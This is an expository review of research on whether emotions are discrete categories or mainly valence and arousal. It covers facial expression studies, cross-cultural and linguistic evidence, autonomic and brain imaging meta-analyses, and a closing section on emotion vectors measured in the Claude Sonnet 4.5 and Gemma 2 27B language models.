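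One way forced choice can raise agreement is by letting participants beat chance on valence alone, as a classification program can. If the options are anger, disgust, fear, sadness, happiness and neutral, someone who perceives only whether a face is pleasant, neutral or unpleasant will get every smile and neutral face right and a quarter of the others by guessing. With equal numbers of each expression, that person will score 50 per cent, compared with 17 per cent by chance. If the task is to match an angry story to a scowl, a smile or a blank face, the same person will be right every time. Some of Ekman and Friesen's trials set one negative face against others, so valence cannot explain all of their results, but an overall score does not show how much it explains.

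The list also hides disagreement. One person might describe a scowling man as frustrated, another as concentrating and a third as staring into the sun, but all three may choose "anger" if it is the closest option. In 1993 Russell showed that people would call the standard angry face "contempt", "disgust" or "frustration" when the list omitted "anger". The words may also guide what people see. Adults are better at choosing a word for a face than at producing one, and children match a scowl to the word "anger" more accurately than to another scowl.

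*Four Misconceptions About Nonverbal Communication* describes critics in the 2010s who objected that the early studies had sampled few cultures and assumed that Western laboratory methods would work anywhere. Two research teams then tested the early studies' claim in other societies. In one project, Maria Gendron and colleagues (2014) asked Americans and Himba people in a remote part of Namibia to sort photographs of the usual six expressions by emotion. The Americans' piles roughly matched the expected pattern. Himba participants kept the smiles together, and most of the wide-eyed faces, but mixed the remaining negative expressions. They often described a pile by what the people in it were doing, such as laughing or looking at something. When the researchers supplied emotion words, both groups' piles moved closer to the expected pattern, though large differences between the groups remained.

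*Emotion Perception in Hadza Hunter-Gatherers* reports two studies of the Hadza, who live in northern Tanzania and get much of their food by hunting and gathering. Ekman's theory holds that expressions evolved as signals among ancestors who lived this way, so the Hadza are an especially relevant group to test. The studies found little evidence that the Hadza perceived the supposedly universal emotions.

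These findings are clearer evidence against universal recognition of discrete emotions than for valence, because telling wide-eyed faces from other unpleasant ones takes a finer distinction than good and bad. The best support for valence comes from a second study by Gendron's team, which used vocal sounds such as laughs and screams. Himba listeners' descriptions of the sounds reflected valence and, less strongly, arousal. When they had to choose between two answers, they did better than chance only if the wrong answer differed in valence from the right one. Disa Sauter and colleagues replied that their own Himba listeners had recognised emotions even when both answers had the same valence. The two teams still disagree about how much the details of the procedure matter.

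Forced choice probably overstates how finely people read faces, but free sorting probably understates it, because people may understand a distinction without thinking to use it. When Souter and colleagues asked 33 healthy adults in Britain to sort photographs of faces into meaningful piles, nine sorted them by who was in the photograph, which doesn't mean they couldn't recognise a smile. Similarly, a Himba participant who describes a face as "laughing" may know that laughing people are usually happy.

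Cowen and colleagues (2021) avoided both tasks by looking at when people make particular expressions. They trained a neural network to recognise 16 types of expression, including awe, concentration and triumph, and applied it to six million videos from 144 countries. Each type had its own pattern of associations with contexts such as weddings and sports, and these patterns were about 70 per cent the same across 12 regions. A difference between good and bad occasions alone could not produce 16 distinct patterns. However, the network learned its categories from the judgements of English speakers in India, so its results show where people make faces that those speakers would call "triumphant". The people in the videos may not feel triumph or see it in one another.

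Later work by Cowen's group let people in each country use their own language. In *Deep learning reveals what facial expressions mean to people in different cultures* (2024), Brooks, Kim and colleagues had 5,833 people in six countries imitate the expressions in 4,659 photographs and rate what each one meant in terms of 48 emotions and mental states. Using a network that predicted the ratings from facial movements alone, they found 28 distinct dimensions of meaning. *How emotion is experienced and expressed in multiple cultures* analysed 45,231 recordings of people reacting to videos in North America, Europe and Japan, and found only 12 dimensions of facial expression that distinguished the feelings people reported. The materials differ too much for an exact comparison, but people may well infer more from facial expressions than the expressions indicate about feelings.

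Gendron's and Cowen's results are more compatible than they first appear. Expressions can vary with the occasion in fine-grained and widely shared ways, even though someone who sees only an isolated photograph can infer little more than valence. Some of the shared pattern may also be recent, since Cowen's participants live in a world connected by television and the internet, while Gendron chose hers because they had little contact with it.

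### One word for several emotions

Dictionaries let researchers compare many more societies than a field experiment can reach. A language colexifies two concepts when it expresses both with one word. *From Text to Thought* gives the examples of English "funny", which can mean humorous or odd, and Russian "ruka", which covers the arm and the hand. If many unrelated languages use one word for the same two concepts, people probably find those concepts similar.

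Joshua Jackson and colleagues (2019) compared 24 emotion concepts in 2,474 languages from 20 major families. For each family, they drew a network linking concepts that languages express with the same word, then looked for groups of closely linked concepts. The groups varied a good deal between families. In Austronesian languages, for instance, "surprise" was close to "fear", while in Tai-Kadai languages it was closer to "hope" and "want". Families that were geographically closer had more similar networks, which suggests that meanings spread through contact or common descent.

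The networks still had some structure in common. In every language family, valence and activation were the strongest predictors of which concepts belonged together, so languages that differed on the neighbours of "anger" seldom put it with "joy". Di Natale, Pellert and Garcia (2021), in *Colexification Networks Encode Affective Meaning*, similarly found that such networks carry information about words' affective ratings. Fukuya, Matsumoto and colleagues (2023), in *Central emotions and hubs in a colexification network*, found that the concepts with the most connections to others were "good", "want", "bad" and "love". "Good" and "bad" are the ends of the valence scale, but many researchers would leave them off a list of emotions, and a study that did so could not have got this result.

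To judge how much emotion vocabularies vary, researchers need to compare them with other vocabularies. *Universal and cultural factors shape body part vocabularies* repeated the analysis with 62 emotion concepts, 21 colours and a set of body parts in 20 language families. It scored how closely the groupings in each pair of families matched, from 0 (no better than chance) to 1 (identical). Body part vocabularies varied less than those for emotions or colours, as we would expect if bodies have more definite parts to name than feelings do. But colour vocabularies also varied, even though people everywhere can see the difference between yellow and green.

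A shared word is also weak evidence that speakers cannot tell two things apart. Russian speakers use one word for arm and hand, but they know the difference and can say which they mean. Speakers of a language with one word for grief and regret may likewise use the rest of the sentence to make the distinction. The dictionaries are limited too, because their compilers had to match each local word to a standard concept such as "anger", so any meaning without a counterpart on the list is left out of the comparison. The networks therefore show how vocabularies group emotions, and they are better evidence against a universal set of emotion words than against a universal set of emotions.

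### If valence is merely easier to detect

All this evidence might arise only because people detect valence more easily than finer distinctions. In the earlier worked example, fear and anger hardly overlapped when the spread was 0.3. Suppose an observer misjudges each score by an amount with a standard deviation of 2. The scores she perceives then have a spread of √(0.3² + 2²), or about 2.02. She tells positive from negative 93 per cent of the time but fear from anger only 69 per cent. These figures are the same as when the emotions themselves overlapped, so a researcher cannot tell from her answers whether the emotions overlap or she misjudges them.

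In that case, brain damage, a small vocabulary or an unfamiliar culture would each impair the finer distinctions first, even if anger and fear were perfectly discrete. The lines of evidence would also be less independent than they look. Children learn emotion words partly by watching people, so a distinction that is hard to see is hard to pass on, and valence may survive in vocabularies for the same reason it survives in patients with brain damage.

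Lindquist and colleagues offer two replies to the objection that the patients sorted faces by valence because it was easier. The first is that healthy adults could also have sorted by valence if it were easier, and didn't. But healthy adults had no need to choose the easier task, which people can still do when their abilities decline. The second reply is stronger. The patients kept confusing negative faces even when they had numbers and words to help them, and grouping by valence is in one respect harder, because it means treating a scowl and a pout as alike although they look different. The infants who separated negative faces but did not group them support this point. How easy a task is seems to depend on whether it requires noticing how faces look or knowing what they mean.

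A better test would make the two distinctions equally difficult. Researchers could test valence with a faint smile and a faint grimace, and test anger versus fear with an obvious scowl and look of terror, after checking that healthy people find both pairs equally hard to tell apart. They could also include several positive emotions, so that patients could not succeed just by recognising a smile. If patients could still tell the faint expressions apart but not the obvious ones, ease of detection could not explain the result.

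## What bodies and brains distinguish

Recordings of the body and brain avoid part of this difficulty, since a pulse quickens whether or not anyone recognises the emotion behind it. But researchers still have to decide which recordings count as anger. They usually go by the film they showed or the memory they asked people to relive, so the design of the experiment still depends on emotion words.

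### The search for a bodily fingerprint

The autonomic nervous system regulates heart rate, blood pressure, sweating and other functions that people do not usually control at will. If Ekman is right, anger and fear should affect it differently. Siegel, Sands and colleagues (2018), in *Emotion Fingerprints or Emotion Populations?*, call an emotion's distinctive bodily pattern its "fingerprint". The pattern need not be identical each time the emotion occurs, but it must be similar enough to identify that emotion and no other. The theory of constructed emotion predicts instead that bodily responses vary with the action a person is preparing, so fear should have no single pattern.

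To compare the two predictions, Siegel and colleagues combined 202 laboratory studies of healthy adults, from a search covering 1950 to 2013. For each study they calculated how far a measure had changed from a resting baseline, in standard deviations. The averages below each rest on at least four results:

| Average change from baseline | Anger | Fear | Disgust | Sadness | Happiness | Neutral task |
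| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Heart rate | 0.52 | 0.49 | 0.07 | 0.36 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Systolic blood pressure | 0.66 | 0.57 | | 0.45 | 0.37 | 0.32 |
| Diastolic blood pressure | 0.57 | 0.14 | | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.21 |
| Breathing rate | 1.47 | 0.91 | | 0.41 | 0.47 | near 0 |
| Skin conductance responses (sweating) | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.48 | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.15 |

No measure rose for one emotion alone. Anger and fear differ most in breathing rate and in diastolic pressure, the pressure between heartbeats. However, the diastolic figure for fear comes from only ten results, and its 95 per cent confidence interval runs from −0.31 to 0.60, which includes the average for anger. The studies barely tested Ekman's prediction that anger sends blood to the hands, which would warm them. They supplied only two temperature results for anger and one for fear.

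Studies of the same emotion also disagreed. Sampling error could not explain about 65 per cent of the variation among heart-rate results for anger, or 83 per cent for fear. The method of inducing the emotion, such as a film or an imagined scene, explained little of this variation. Siegel and colleagues conclude that the variation belongs to emotion itself, though they acknowledge that few studies had varied the situation in enough detail to test that directly. Because the analysis combined study averages, it shows that results differed between laboratories but does not directly show that one person's anger varies from day to day.

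An emotion's fingerprint might lie in the combination of measures, so the researchers trained a program to name the emotion from all of them together. It was right in 76 of 241 cases, or 31.5 per cent. Always answering "anger" would have been right in 75. But the program had limited data. Each case was a study's average, and the researchers had to estimate more than half of the values because most studies had recorded only a few measures.

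### Valence in the same recordings

The table doesn't support the idea that the autonomic nervous system registers valence but not emotions. Happiness and sadness have opposite valence, yet their averages are close in every row and nearly identical for heart rate, breathing and sweating. Siegel and colleagues did not set out to test valence, but their program's mistakes also cast doubt on this idea. It assigned 67 per cent of the happiness cases to one of the four unpleasant emotions, compared with 79 per cent of the cases that really were unpleasant.

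Other bodily measures may do better. Siegel and colleagues left out recordings of facial muscles, partly because the two that researchers measure most often, one that draws the brows together and one that pulls up the corners of the mouth, generally follow valence. *Psychophysiological Effects of Downregulating Negative Emotions* also lists heart rate and the startle reflex as measures that follow valence, and skin conductance and pupil size as measures that follow arousal. The averages in the table give little support for heart rate as a measure of valence. So the lack of a bodily fingerprint for anger is evidence against a simple bodily basis for anger, but not evidence that valence has one.

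### How defenders of distinct patterns reply

Robert Levenson, who worked with Ekman on the early recordings, argues that laboratory emotions, such as fear induced by a photograph of a snake, may be too weak to produce the full pattern. He also thinks the pattern may depend partly on the nerves of the gut, which are very hard to record. The first objection is reasonable, but if it is right, more rigorous methods of inducing an emotion should give clearer results. Siegel and colleagues rated the studies on the rigor of their methods and found that it made no significant difference to effect sizes. However, their ratings were fairly coarse, and no laboratory method comes close to real danger.

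Sylvia Kreibig reviewed 134 studies in 2010 and concluded, unlike Siegel's group, that emotions have distinct autonomic patterns. She reported the most typical response for each of 16 emotions. According to Siegel and colleagues, she did not weight studies by size or define "typical" numerically, so her method could make a pattern look more regular than it is. Kreibig also proposed that some emotions have subforms. Disgust at contamination, for example, might differ from disgust at a mutilated body. If so, averaging the two would hide both patterns. Discrete states could then still exist, but they would no longer correspond to the word "disgust". Researchers would have to specify the subforms in advance, because otherwise they could keep dividing a failed category until each part looked consistent.

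Averaging over a whole film may also hide patterns that come and go. *Dynamic autonomic nervous system states arise during emotions* looked for recurring bodily states that could appear at any moment of any film. Some states occurred more often during certain films. This is better evidence for the defenders than a difference in averages, because the analysis found the states without using the emotion labels. But the participants, all healthy older adults, saw the films in the same order, so tiredness or the order itself could have contributed to this pattern.

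### Regions of the brain

Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) detects changes in blood oxygen, which indicate how active each part of the brain is. For decades researchers looked for fear in the amygdala, a small structure deep in the temporal lobe, and for disgust in the insula, a folded area of cortex. Lindquist, Wager and colleagues tested this in *The brain basis of emotion* (2012) by pooling brain-imaging studies of anger, fear, disgust, sadness and happiness. According to *Basic Emotions in Human Neuroscience*, they compared the activity for one emotion with the average for the other four in areas about 10 millimetres across. Every area that responded to one emotion also responded to at least one other. Some earlier meta-analyses, however, had linked particular regions to particular emotions.

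An area of that size contains millions of nerve cells, so anger and fear could activate different cells within the same area. The method is especially unsuited to testing Panksepp's theory, because many of the circuits he proposed run through small structures deep in the brain. The result is strong evidence against a "fear centre" large enough to show up in ordinary scans, but much weaker evidence that the brain does nothing distinctive during fear.

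The search for valence went no better. Two meta-analyses published in 2003 had disagreed about it. In Lindquist's account, one found no areas that were consistently more active during positive or negative affect, while the other did find some. Lindquist (2016) and her colleagues returned to the question in *The Brain Basis of Positive and Negative Affect*, with 397 studies and 6,827 participants. They compared three hypotheses:

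- One system becomes steadily more or less active as feelings go from negative to positive.
- Separate systems support positive and negative affect, much as Cacioppo and Berntson's model suggests.
- A flexible set of regions takes part in both.

The results favoured the third. No brain region was specific to positive or to negative affect, so valence has no simple location either. If the 2012 result proved that anger is not real, this one would prove the same about pleasure.

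Brain regions that respond to both positive and negative feelings may still process them differently. *Affect and the Brain's Functional Organization* scanned people at rest and related their brain activity to their levels of positive and negative affect. Several regions, including part of the prefrontal cortex, were associated with both, but no connection between regions was associated with both. For instance, that prefrontal area's connection to the thalamus varied with positive affect, while its connection to an area involved in planning movement varied with negative affect.

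A brain region can also respond to emotional material without distinguishing good from bad. In *Layer-specific, retinotopically-diffuse modulation in human visual cortex*, frightened faces produced more activity than neutral ones in every visual area, and happy faces produced a smaller increase in many of them. The researchers call this a "valence effect", but activity that rises for both fear and happiness comes closer to measuring how much a face matters to the viewer.

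### Patterns that track valence

Since about 2010, many researchers have looked at patterns of brain activity instead of averages. A scanner divides the brain into small cubes called voxels. If pleasant tastes activate one set of voxels in a region and unpleasant tastes activate another set of the same size, the region's average activity will be equal for both, but a program that uses the activity of each voxel can tell the tastes apart.

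Chikazoe and colleagues (2014) used this approach to ask whether pleasantness has anything in common across the senses, scanning people as they looked at pictures and tasted liquids. In the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, patterns related to the valence of pictures also predicted the valence of tastes. A sunset and a sweet drink share almost no physical features, so a pattern that predicts valence for both is good evidence for a common code. They also found patterns specific to each sense. *Modality-specific and modality-general representations of subjective value in frontal cortex* reports a similar combination for sights and sounds, although it measured how valuable people had come to believe each sight or sound was, which may differ from how it made them feel.

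Valence can also be decoded across people. *Identifying Core Affect in Individuals from fMRI Responses* used clips with sound and found that a program trained only on other people's scans could identify a person's valence and arousal. The researchers had removed the influence of simpler features of the clips, so it is less likely that the program was just detecting brightness or loudness. *Valence Encoding Signals in the Human Amygdala and the Willingness to Eat* reported a more modest result. Patterns in the amygdala tracked how much 30 people liked different foods, with an average effect of about half a standard deviation, while patterns in the primary visual cortex did not.

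Negative affect is not uniform. Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015), in *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, found a pattern of brain activity that distinguished strong from weak negative reactions to pictures with 93.5 per cent accuracy. The pattern was spread over many brain systems, and no single system was necessary. It did not respond to physical pain, though pain is also unpleasant. It therefore measures the negative feeling that pictures cause rather than negative feeling in general.

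Čeko and colleagues (2022) exposed people to painful heat, painful pressure, unpleasant sounds and unpleasant pictures. They found one brain pattern that tracked negative affect across all four, and others that were specific to one type of stimulus. A program trained only on pictures could easily pick up the part specific to pictures, which would explain why Chang's pattern failed to respond to pain. Watching someone else in pain may involve a different pattern again. *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues* describes patterns trained to detect it. These separated other negative pictures from neutral ones only 58 to 61 per cent of the time, compared with 86 per cent for a pattern trained for that purpose.

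These studies support distinguishing kinds of negative feeling by their source. Pain and an ugly noise are unpleasant in different ways, and a person can experience either without feeling anger, fear or sadness.

### Programs that recognise named emotions

Other researchers have trained programs to match brain scans to emotion words. Kragel and LaBar (2015) scanned 32 people as they watched films and listened to music chosen to evoke seven states. Saarimäki and colleagues (2016) studied 48 people, using films in some experiments and imagined scenes in others. Both teams found patterns of brain activity that distinguished the emotions better than chance.

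In *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses* (2015), Wager and colleagues used published results from 2,159 participants to build a model that identified which of five emotions a study had investigated with 66 per cent accuracy. The model probably used more than valence. Happiness was the only pleasant emotion of the five, so a program that perfectly detected valence and guessed among the other four would be right 40 per cent of the time if the emotions were equally common. The patterns for each emotion extended across many brain systems, including ones for attention and perception. The amygdala was involved in fear and the insula in disgust, but neither region was necessary or sufficient.

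Part of that success may come from how researchers study each emotion. In *Comparing supervised and unsupervised approaches to emotion categorization in the human brain*, Azari, Westlin and colleagues (2020) point out that Wager's team found systematic differences in method between studies of different emotions, and that a program could also identify the methods from the scans. If experimenters tended to study disgust with pictures and sadness with memories, a program that detected looking and remembering would appear to detect disgust and sadness.

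Individual experiments have a related weakness. Kragel and LaBar used four stimuli per category. Four films that evoke anger can also share features that most anger lacks, such as shouting. Testing the program on new people who watch the same films does not remove this problem, and testing it on music as well as films removes only part of it. The labels can also be wrong for parts of a film. *Brain networks subserving functional core processes of emotions identified with componential modeling* asked viewers about short events within films and found that an event did not always evoke the emotion that people had assigned to the whole clip.

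A discrete state should also produce a similar pattern from one study to the next. Azari and colleagues report that the patterns for a given emotion differed between the studies by Kragel and LaBar, Saarimäki's team and Wager's team. Bodily recordings also differed between studies, even when Siegel's group compared two experiments that had used identical films and music. These differences might come from small samples and different methods of analysis. But a pattern trained in one laboratory cannot count as the brain's mark of anger until it reliably identifies anger in another, with new people and new kinds of provocation.

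### How a classifier can succeed without a fingerprint

A pattern that identifies an emotion does not have to appear in any single instance of that emotion. Siegel and colleagues compare such a pattern to the average American family, which had 3.13 members in 2014 even though no actual family did.

Suppose a researcher records 25 independent features, each present in 60 per cent of angry episodes and 40 per cent of frightened ones. A program that labels an episode "anger" whenever at least 13 features are present will be right about 85 per cent of the time. The pattern it has learned for anger includes all 25 features, but only about one angry episode in 350,000 will have them all, and two angry episodes may have few features in common. Angry episodes average 15 features and frightened ones 10, with a standard deviation of about 2.4, so the two groups overlap heavily.

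With 400 such features, the averages would be 240 and 160 and the standard deviation about 10, so the groups would hardly overlap and the program would almost never make a mistake. There would be a real boundary between anger and fear even though no single feature was reliable and no episode showed the full pattern. The absence of a shared fingerprint therefore counts against a strict view like Ekman's, but not against the looser kinds that Scarantino and Griffiths defend. To tell the cases apart, researchers need to know how the episodes are distributed, which accuracy alone doesn't reveal.

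### Grouping the recordings without labels

Azari's team therefore compared two methods on the same data. One was a supervised classifier, trained on emotion labels. The other was an unsupervised cluster analysis, which used no labels and also determined the number of groups. If emotions form clear natural groups, the two methods should roughly agree. The team included both Barrett and Philip Kragel, whose own classifier is among those described above.

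| Data | Supervised accuracy | Groups found without labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| fMRI scans of 16 people imagining happy, sad and frightening scenes | 46% (chance 33%) | One group for eight people, two for six, three for two; emotions mixed in each |
| Heart recordings from 46 people in daily life, labelled with each person's three commonest emotion words | 47% (better than programs trained on shuffled labels) | A varying number for each person; emotions mixed in each |
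| Ratings of videos on 14 general scales, labelled with nine emotions | 47% (chance 11%) | Three groups, each containing several emotions |

In all three cases Azari and colleagues could predict the labels better than chance, but the groups they found without using the labels did not match those labels. The heart recordings are particularly relevant to Levenson's objection that laboratory emotions are too weak, because they were made during ordinary life. They come from *Context-aware experience sampling reveals the scale of variation in affective experience*, in which a phone asked people what they were feeling whenever their heart rhythm changed markedly while they were not moving.

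The program's 46 per cent accuracy on the brain data is low, and because each person heard every scene twice, it may sometimes have recognised a scene from its training. But the scenes included unusual combinations, such as unpleasant happiness, which makes it harder to explain the program's success by valence alone.

Azari and colleagues leave open two explanations for the mismatch. The emotion words may not correspond to natural groups in the brain or body. Or they may correspond, but the differences between emotions may be small compared with other variation in the recordings, such as whether the person is alert, bored or hungry. An unsupervised program finds the largest regularities, so it could miss these smaller differences, just as a program sorting holiday photographs might separate beaches from forests rather than group the photographs by who is in them.

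The researchers tested whether their method could find groups by creating artificial brain scans with three clear categories and adding random noise. The method recovered the categories better than chance even when the noise was extremely strong, so the real scans are unlikely to have contained groups as clear as the artificial ones. But real scans also contain organised changes unrelated to the task, which can produce false groups more easily than random noise can.

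The groups in the brain and heart data did not match people's valence or arousal either. Few people would conclude that the participants' pleasant and unpleasant feelings were not really different, and a method that misses valence can miss fear too. In the video ratings, however, one of the three groups contained all the pleasant emotions among the nine: adoration, aesthetic appreciation, awe, nostalgia, romance and sexual desire. Valence emerged there without emotion labels, but the scales included direct questions about how pleasant the experience was, which made valence considerably easier to find.

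### Categories and dimensions in the same scans

Horikawa and colleagues (2020) compared how well emotion categories and general scales, such as valence and arousal, predicted the same brain activity. They scanned five people watching more than 2,000 of the videos from Cowen and Keltner's study, and the categories predicted the activity better. They collected much more data on each person than most studies do, by scanning a few people for many hours. The result agrees with the self-report evidence behind semantic space theory, but it has the same limitations, including the advantage that 34 categories have over 14 scales.

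A more recent study, *Emotion knowledge is structured in a grid-like coordinate system*, gives more support to dimensions. When an animal moves around, some of its brain cells fire at regularly spaced locations that form a grid. Brain scans can detect an indirect sign of such a code in people. The study reports one in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, behind the forehead, for judgements of emotional material arranged by valence and arousal. Participants also rated the material for emotions such as anger, fear and happiness. A map calculated from those ratings alone closely resembled the map from direct valence and arousal ratings, with a disparity of 0.20, where 0 would be a perfect match.

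The two studies are compatible, because two dimensions can fit the data well and still leave smaller differences that Horikawa's analysis could use. The grid study is also about how people judge emotional material, which may differ from what they feel.

Comparing accuracy figures across these studies is misleading because the tests for valence are usually easier. Chang's 93.5 per cent comes from a choice between strong and weak reactions, where chance is 50 per cent, while Wager's 66 per cent comes from a choice among five emotions. Unpleasant pictures are also often more arousing than neutral ones, so a program can succeed by detecting arousal. *Neural representation of emotional valence in human amygdala and surrounding regions* used a fairer set of 60 photographs, in which the positive and negative ones were equally arousing. Tests of anger against fear likewise need to match the two emotions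 for arousal and unpleasantness, and to include many different causes of each.

The best evidence on valence is that some patterns of brain activity are shared between people and between senses as different as sight and taste. This supports a common code for how good or bad something is, alongside codes that depend on its source, but not a pleasure centre or an autonomic signature of feeling good.

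The evidence supports differences between emotion categories beyond valence, since programs can predict emotion labels in ways that valence alone probably cannot explain. It is weakest on the points that matter most for treating emotions as discrete states. Researchers have not found a pattern for anger that holds across laboratories and situations, or a difference between anger and fear that appears before someone names the emotion.

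## How emotion concepts are arranged inside language models

Language models are easier to measure than brains because researchers can read every activation exactly, run the same model on hundreds of thousands of texts, and repeat a measurement with one detail changed. But they still have to decide which texts express anger, so emotion words shape these experiments from the start, as they do in brain imaging studies.

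The earliest findings concerned sentiment, meaning how positive or negative a text is. Hollowell (2026), in *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model*, recounts that Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network in 2017 only to predict the next byte of text, and that a single unit in it came to track sentiment. Curt Tigges and colleagues found a sentiment direction in newer language models in 2023. Sentiment is close to valence, so neither finding showed whether a model also distinguishes fear from anger.

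### From stories to vectors

In April 2026 a team at the AI company Anthropic extended the search to 171 emotion words. Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, then one of the company's leading models. They computed an emotion vector for each word in four steps:

1. They had Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about a character who feels the emotion. They used 100 topics, such as an employee who has to train a replacement, and asked for 12 stories per topic and emotion, which makes 205,200 in all. The instructions banned the emotion word and its direct synonyms, so each story had to convey the feeling through behaviour, bodily sensations, speech and circumstances.
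2. They ran every story through the model and recorded the activations at each layer. Within a story they averaged over all tokens from the fiftieth onward, because by then the emotion should be apparent.
3. They averaged the results over the 1,200 stories for one emotion and subtracted the average over all 171 emotions. This removes whatever the stories have in common, such as being English fiction.
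4. They recorded activations for a set of emotionally neutral dialogues and found the main principal components of these, taking enough to cover half the variance. They then removed the part of each emotion vector that lay along those components, since it probably reflected something other than emotion.

In symbols, let *m*ₑ be the average for emotion *e* and *M* the average over all the emotions. The difference is *d*ₑ = *m*ₑ − *M*, and the emotion vector is

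*v*ₑ = *d*ₑ − Σₖ (*d*ₑ · *p*ₖ) *p*ₖ

where *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the neutral components, each of length 1, and *d*ₑ · *p*ₖ is the score of *d*ₑ along one of them.

To illustrate the last two steps, suppose each list of activations had only three numbers and there were three emotions, with averages of (9, −3, 2) for "afraid", (8, −3, −1) for "angry" and (7, 6, −1) for "joyful". The overall average is (8, 0, 0), and subtracting it leaves (1, −3, 2), (0, −3, −1) and (−1, 6, −1). If the neutral dialogues vary only in the first number, the final step sets that number to zero. Researchers usually compare the resulting vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite directions. Here the similarity is 0.61 between "afraid" and "angry" and −0.91 between "afraid" and "joyful". The second number mostly separates good emotions from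 bad ones, and the third separates fear from anger.

Because of the subtraction, every vector depends on which emotion words are on the list. The "afraid" vector describes how fear stories differ from the average emotional story rather than from neutral text, and adding more joyful words to the list would change it. The vectors also describe emotions as Sonnet 4.5 writes about them in fiction. Sofroniew and colleagues read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that they conveyed the intended feeling. Hollowell later had the same model write a new set and checked 300 of those stories, 298 of which clearly showed the right emotion.

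### Valence and arousal in Claude

For most of their analyses, Sofroniew and colleagues used a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model. In that layer, related emotions such as fear and anxiety had similar vectors, while the vectors for joy and sadness had a negative similarity. The first principal component of the 171 vectors accounted for about 26 per cent of their variance and ran from fear and panic to joy and optimism. The second accounted for about 15 per cent and separated serene or reflective states from angry or playful ones. Both shares are large, since each of the 170 possible components would account for about 0.6 per cent if the vectors pointed in unrelated directions.

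To check what the components meant, the researchers compared them with human ratings that Russell and Albert Mehrabian published in 1977, which covered 45 of the 171 words. Across those 45 words, PC1 correlated with rated pleasure at 0.81, and PC2 correlated with rated arousal at 0.66. PC1 therefore accounts for about two-thirds of the variance in human valence ratings, and PC2 for a little under half of the variance in arousal ratings.

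This did not surprise Sofroniew and colleagues, who expected a much simpler program to recover similar structure from the same stories. They treated the result as a check that their vectors carried emotional meaning. They also noted that the method would work for hunger or physical soreness, so having a vector for "guilty" does not give guilt a special status in the model.

### The same procedure in a second model

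In September 2026 Hollowell repeated the procedure on Gemma 2 27B, a Google model whose weights anyone can download, using the same word list, prompts and two-thirds depth. Gemma 2 27B is a base model, trained to predict text but not to act as an assistant. The table compares the results. Its last column gives the result of the same calculation before any layer has run, using only the fixed list of numbers that the model stores for each token.

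| | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Gemma 2 27B, layer 31 of 46 | Gemma 2 27B, before any layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| PC1's share of the variance | 26% | 26.7% | 23.1% |
| PC2's share of the variance | 15% | 13.4% | 14.5% |
| Correlation of PC1 with human valence | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.48 |
| Correlation of PC2 with human arousal | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.18 |

These correlations are imprecise because they are based on only 45 words. Hollowell's 95 per cent confidence intervals at layer 31 run from 0.54 to 0.85 for valence and from 0.48 to 0.80 for arousal, so both include Claude's figures. The valence result shows that a model can have a valence axis without any training as an assistant.

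Arousal did as well in Gemma as in Claude by this comparison, but Hollowell did not count it as replicated because an axis also had to be consistent across layers and word lists of different lengths. Valence met this requirement. Its correlation rose from about 0.5 in the early layers to about 0.74 and stayed near there until close to the final layer. The correlation between PC2 and arousal, however, was −0.28 at layer 10, 0.47 at layer 17 and −0.41 at layer 26, and became reliably positive only from layer 27. When Hollowell recalculated the components from random sets of 27 emotions, arousal moved off PC2 in two out of three sets, and the median correlation fell to 0.43.

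The model may still contain information about arousal. At layer 31, the best combination of PC2 and PC3 matched human arousal at 0.75, better than PC2 alone. When two components are nearly the same size, as these are (13.4 and 11.6 per cent), a small change in the data can rotate one into the other. Arousal can then lie in the plane they define without lining up with either component. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that arousal occupied a mixture of PC2 and PC3 in Claude, depending on the layer, though they did not apply Hollowell's stricter test.

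The share of variance explained by PC1 also depends on the layer. In Gemma it was 43 per cent at layer 10 and about 27 per cent around layer 31. Yet PC1 matched human valence less well in the early layers, even though it explained more of the variance there. A figure like 26 per cent describes one layer and one list of words, and does not measure how much of a model's representation of emotion is valence.

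### The choice of words

The word list affects more than arousal, because its 171 words do not name equally distinct emotions. It includes "afraid", "frightened", "scared" and "terrified", and in Gemma the vectors for "afraid" and "scared" have a similarity of 0.987. Principal component analysis treats each word as a separate point, so a feeling with many names gets more weight than a feeling with one. Adding ten more words for fear would increase the variance along whatever direction separates fear from the other emotions.

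The list also leans towards the negative. In Gemma, 93 of the words fall on the unpleasant side of PC1. Hollowell used Mohammad's ratings, which cover 161 of the words, to check whether the model placed words lower than people would. Based on those ratings, 101 of these should have been on the negative side, but only 88 were, so the imbalance comes from the list and not from the model.

### What static word embeddings already contain

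A token's static embedding is the list of numbers that represents it before the first layer, and it is the same in every context. Hollowell averaged the embeddings of all the tokens in the stories, then applied the same subtraction and removal of neutral components. This calculation ignores word order.

Much of the arrangement was already there. "Afraid" and "scared" had a similarity of 0.96, and the full table of similarities between emotions had a 0.88 match with the table at layer 31, where 1 would be a perfect match. This makes sense if fear stories tend to mention the same things, such as pounding hearts and footsteps, because averaging their words would then be enough to bring "afraid" and "scared" together. Hollowell cites a 2016 study by Geoff Hollis and Chris Westbury that likewise found valence, but not arousal, among the leading components of static word embeddings.

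Processing by the layers improved the match with human valence from 0.48 to 0.72 and the match with human arousal from 0.18 to 0.67. Hollowell concludes that the network has to build its own representation of arousal. That may be right, but the comparison uses only PC2, and in Gemma's earlier layers arousal lined up better with PC1 or PC3. Some of the apparent absence of arousal may therefore come from measuring it on the wrong component.

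The embeddings also come from training on human writing, so the agreement between a model's PC1 and human ratings is better evidence about language than about how human feelings are organised.

### Clusters that change from run to run

Both studies also sorted their vectors into ten clusters. One of Claude's clusters contained anger, hostility and frustration, and another contained sadness, grief and melancholy. Gemma's included separate clusters for anger, fear and guilt. Since anger and fear are both unpleasant and high in arousal, a model that represented only valence and arousal would probably mix their words together.

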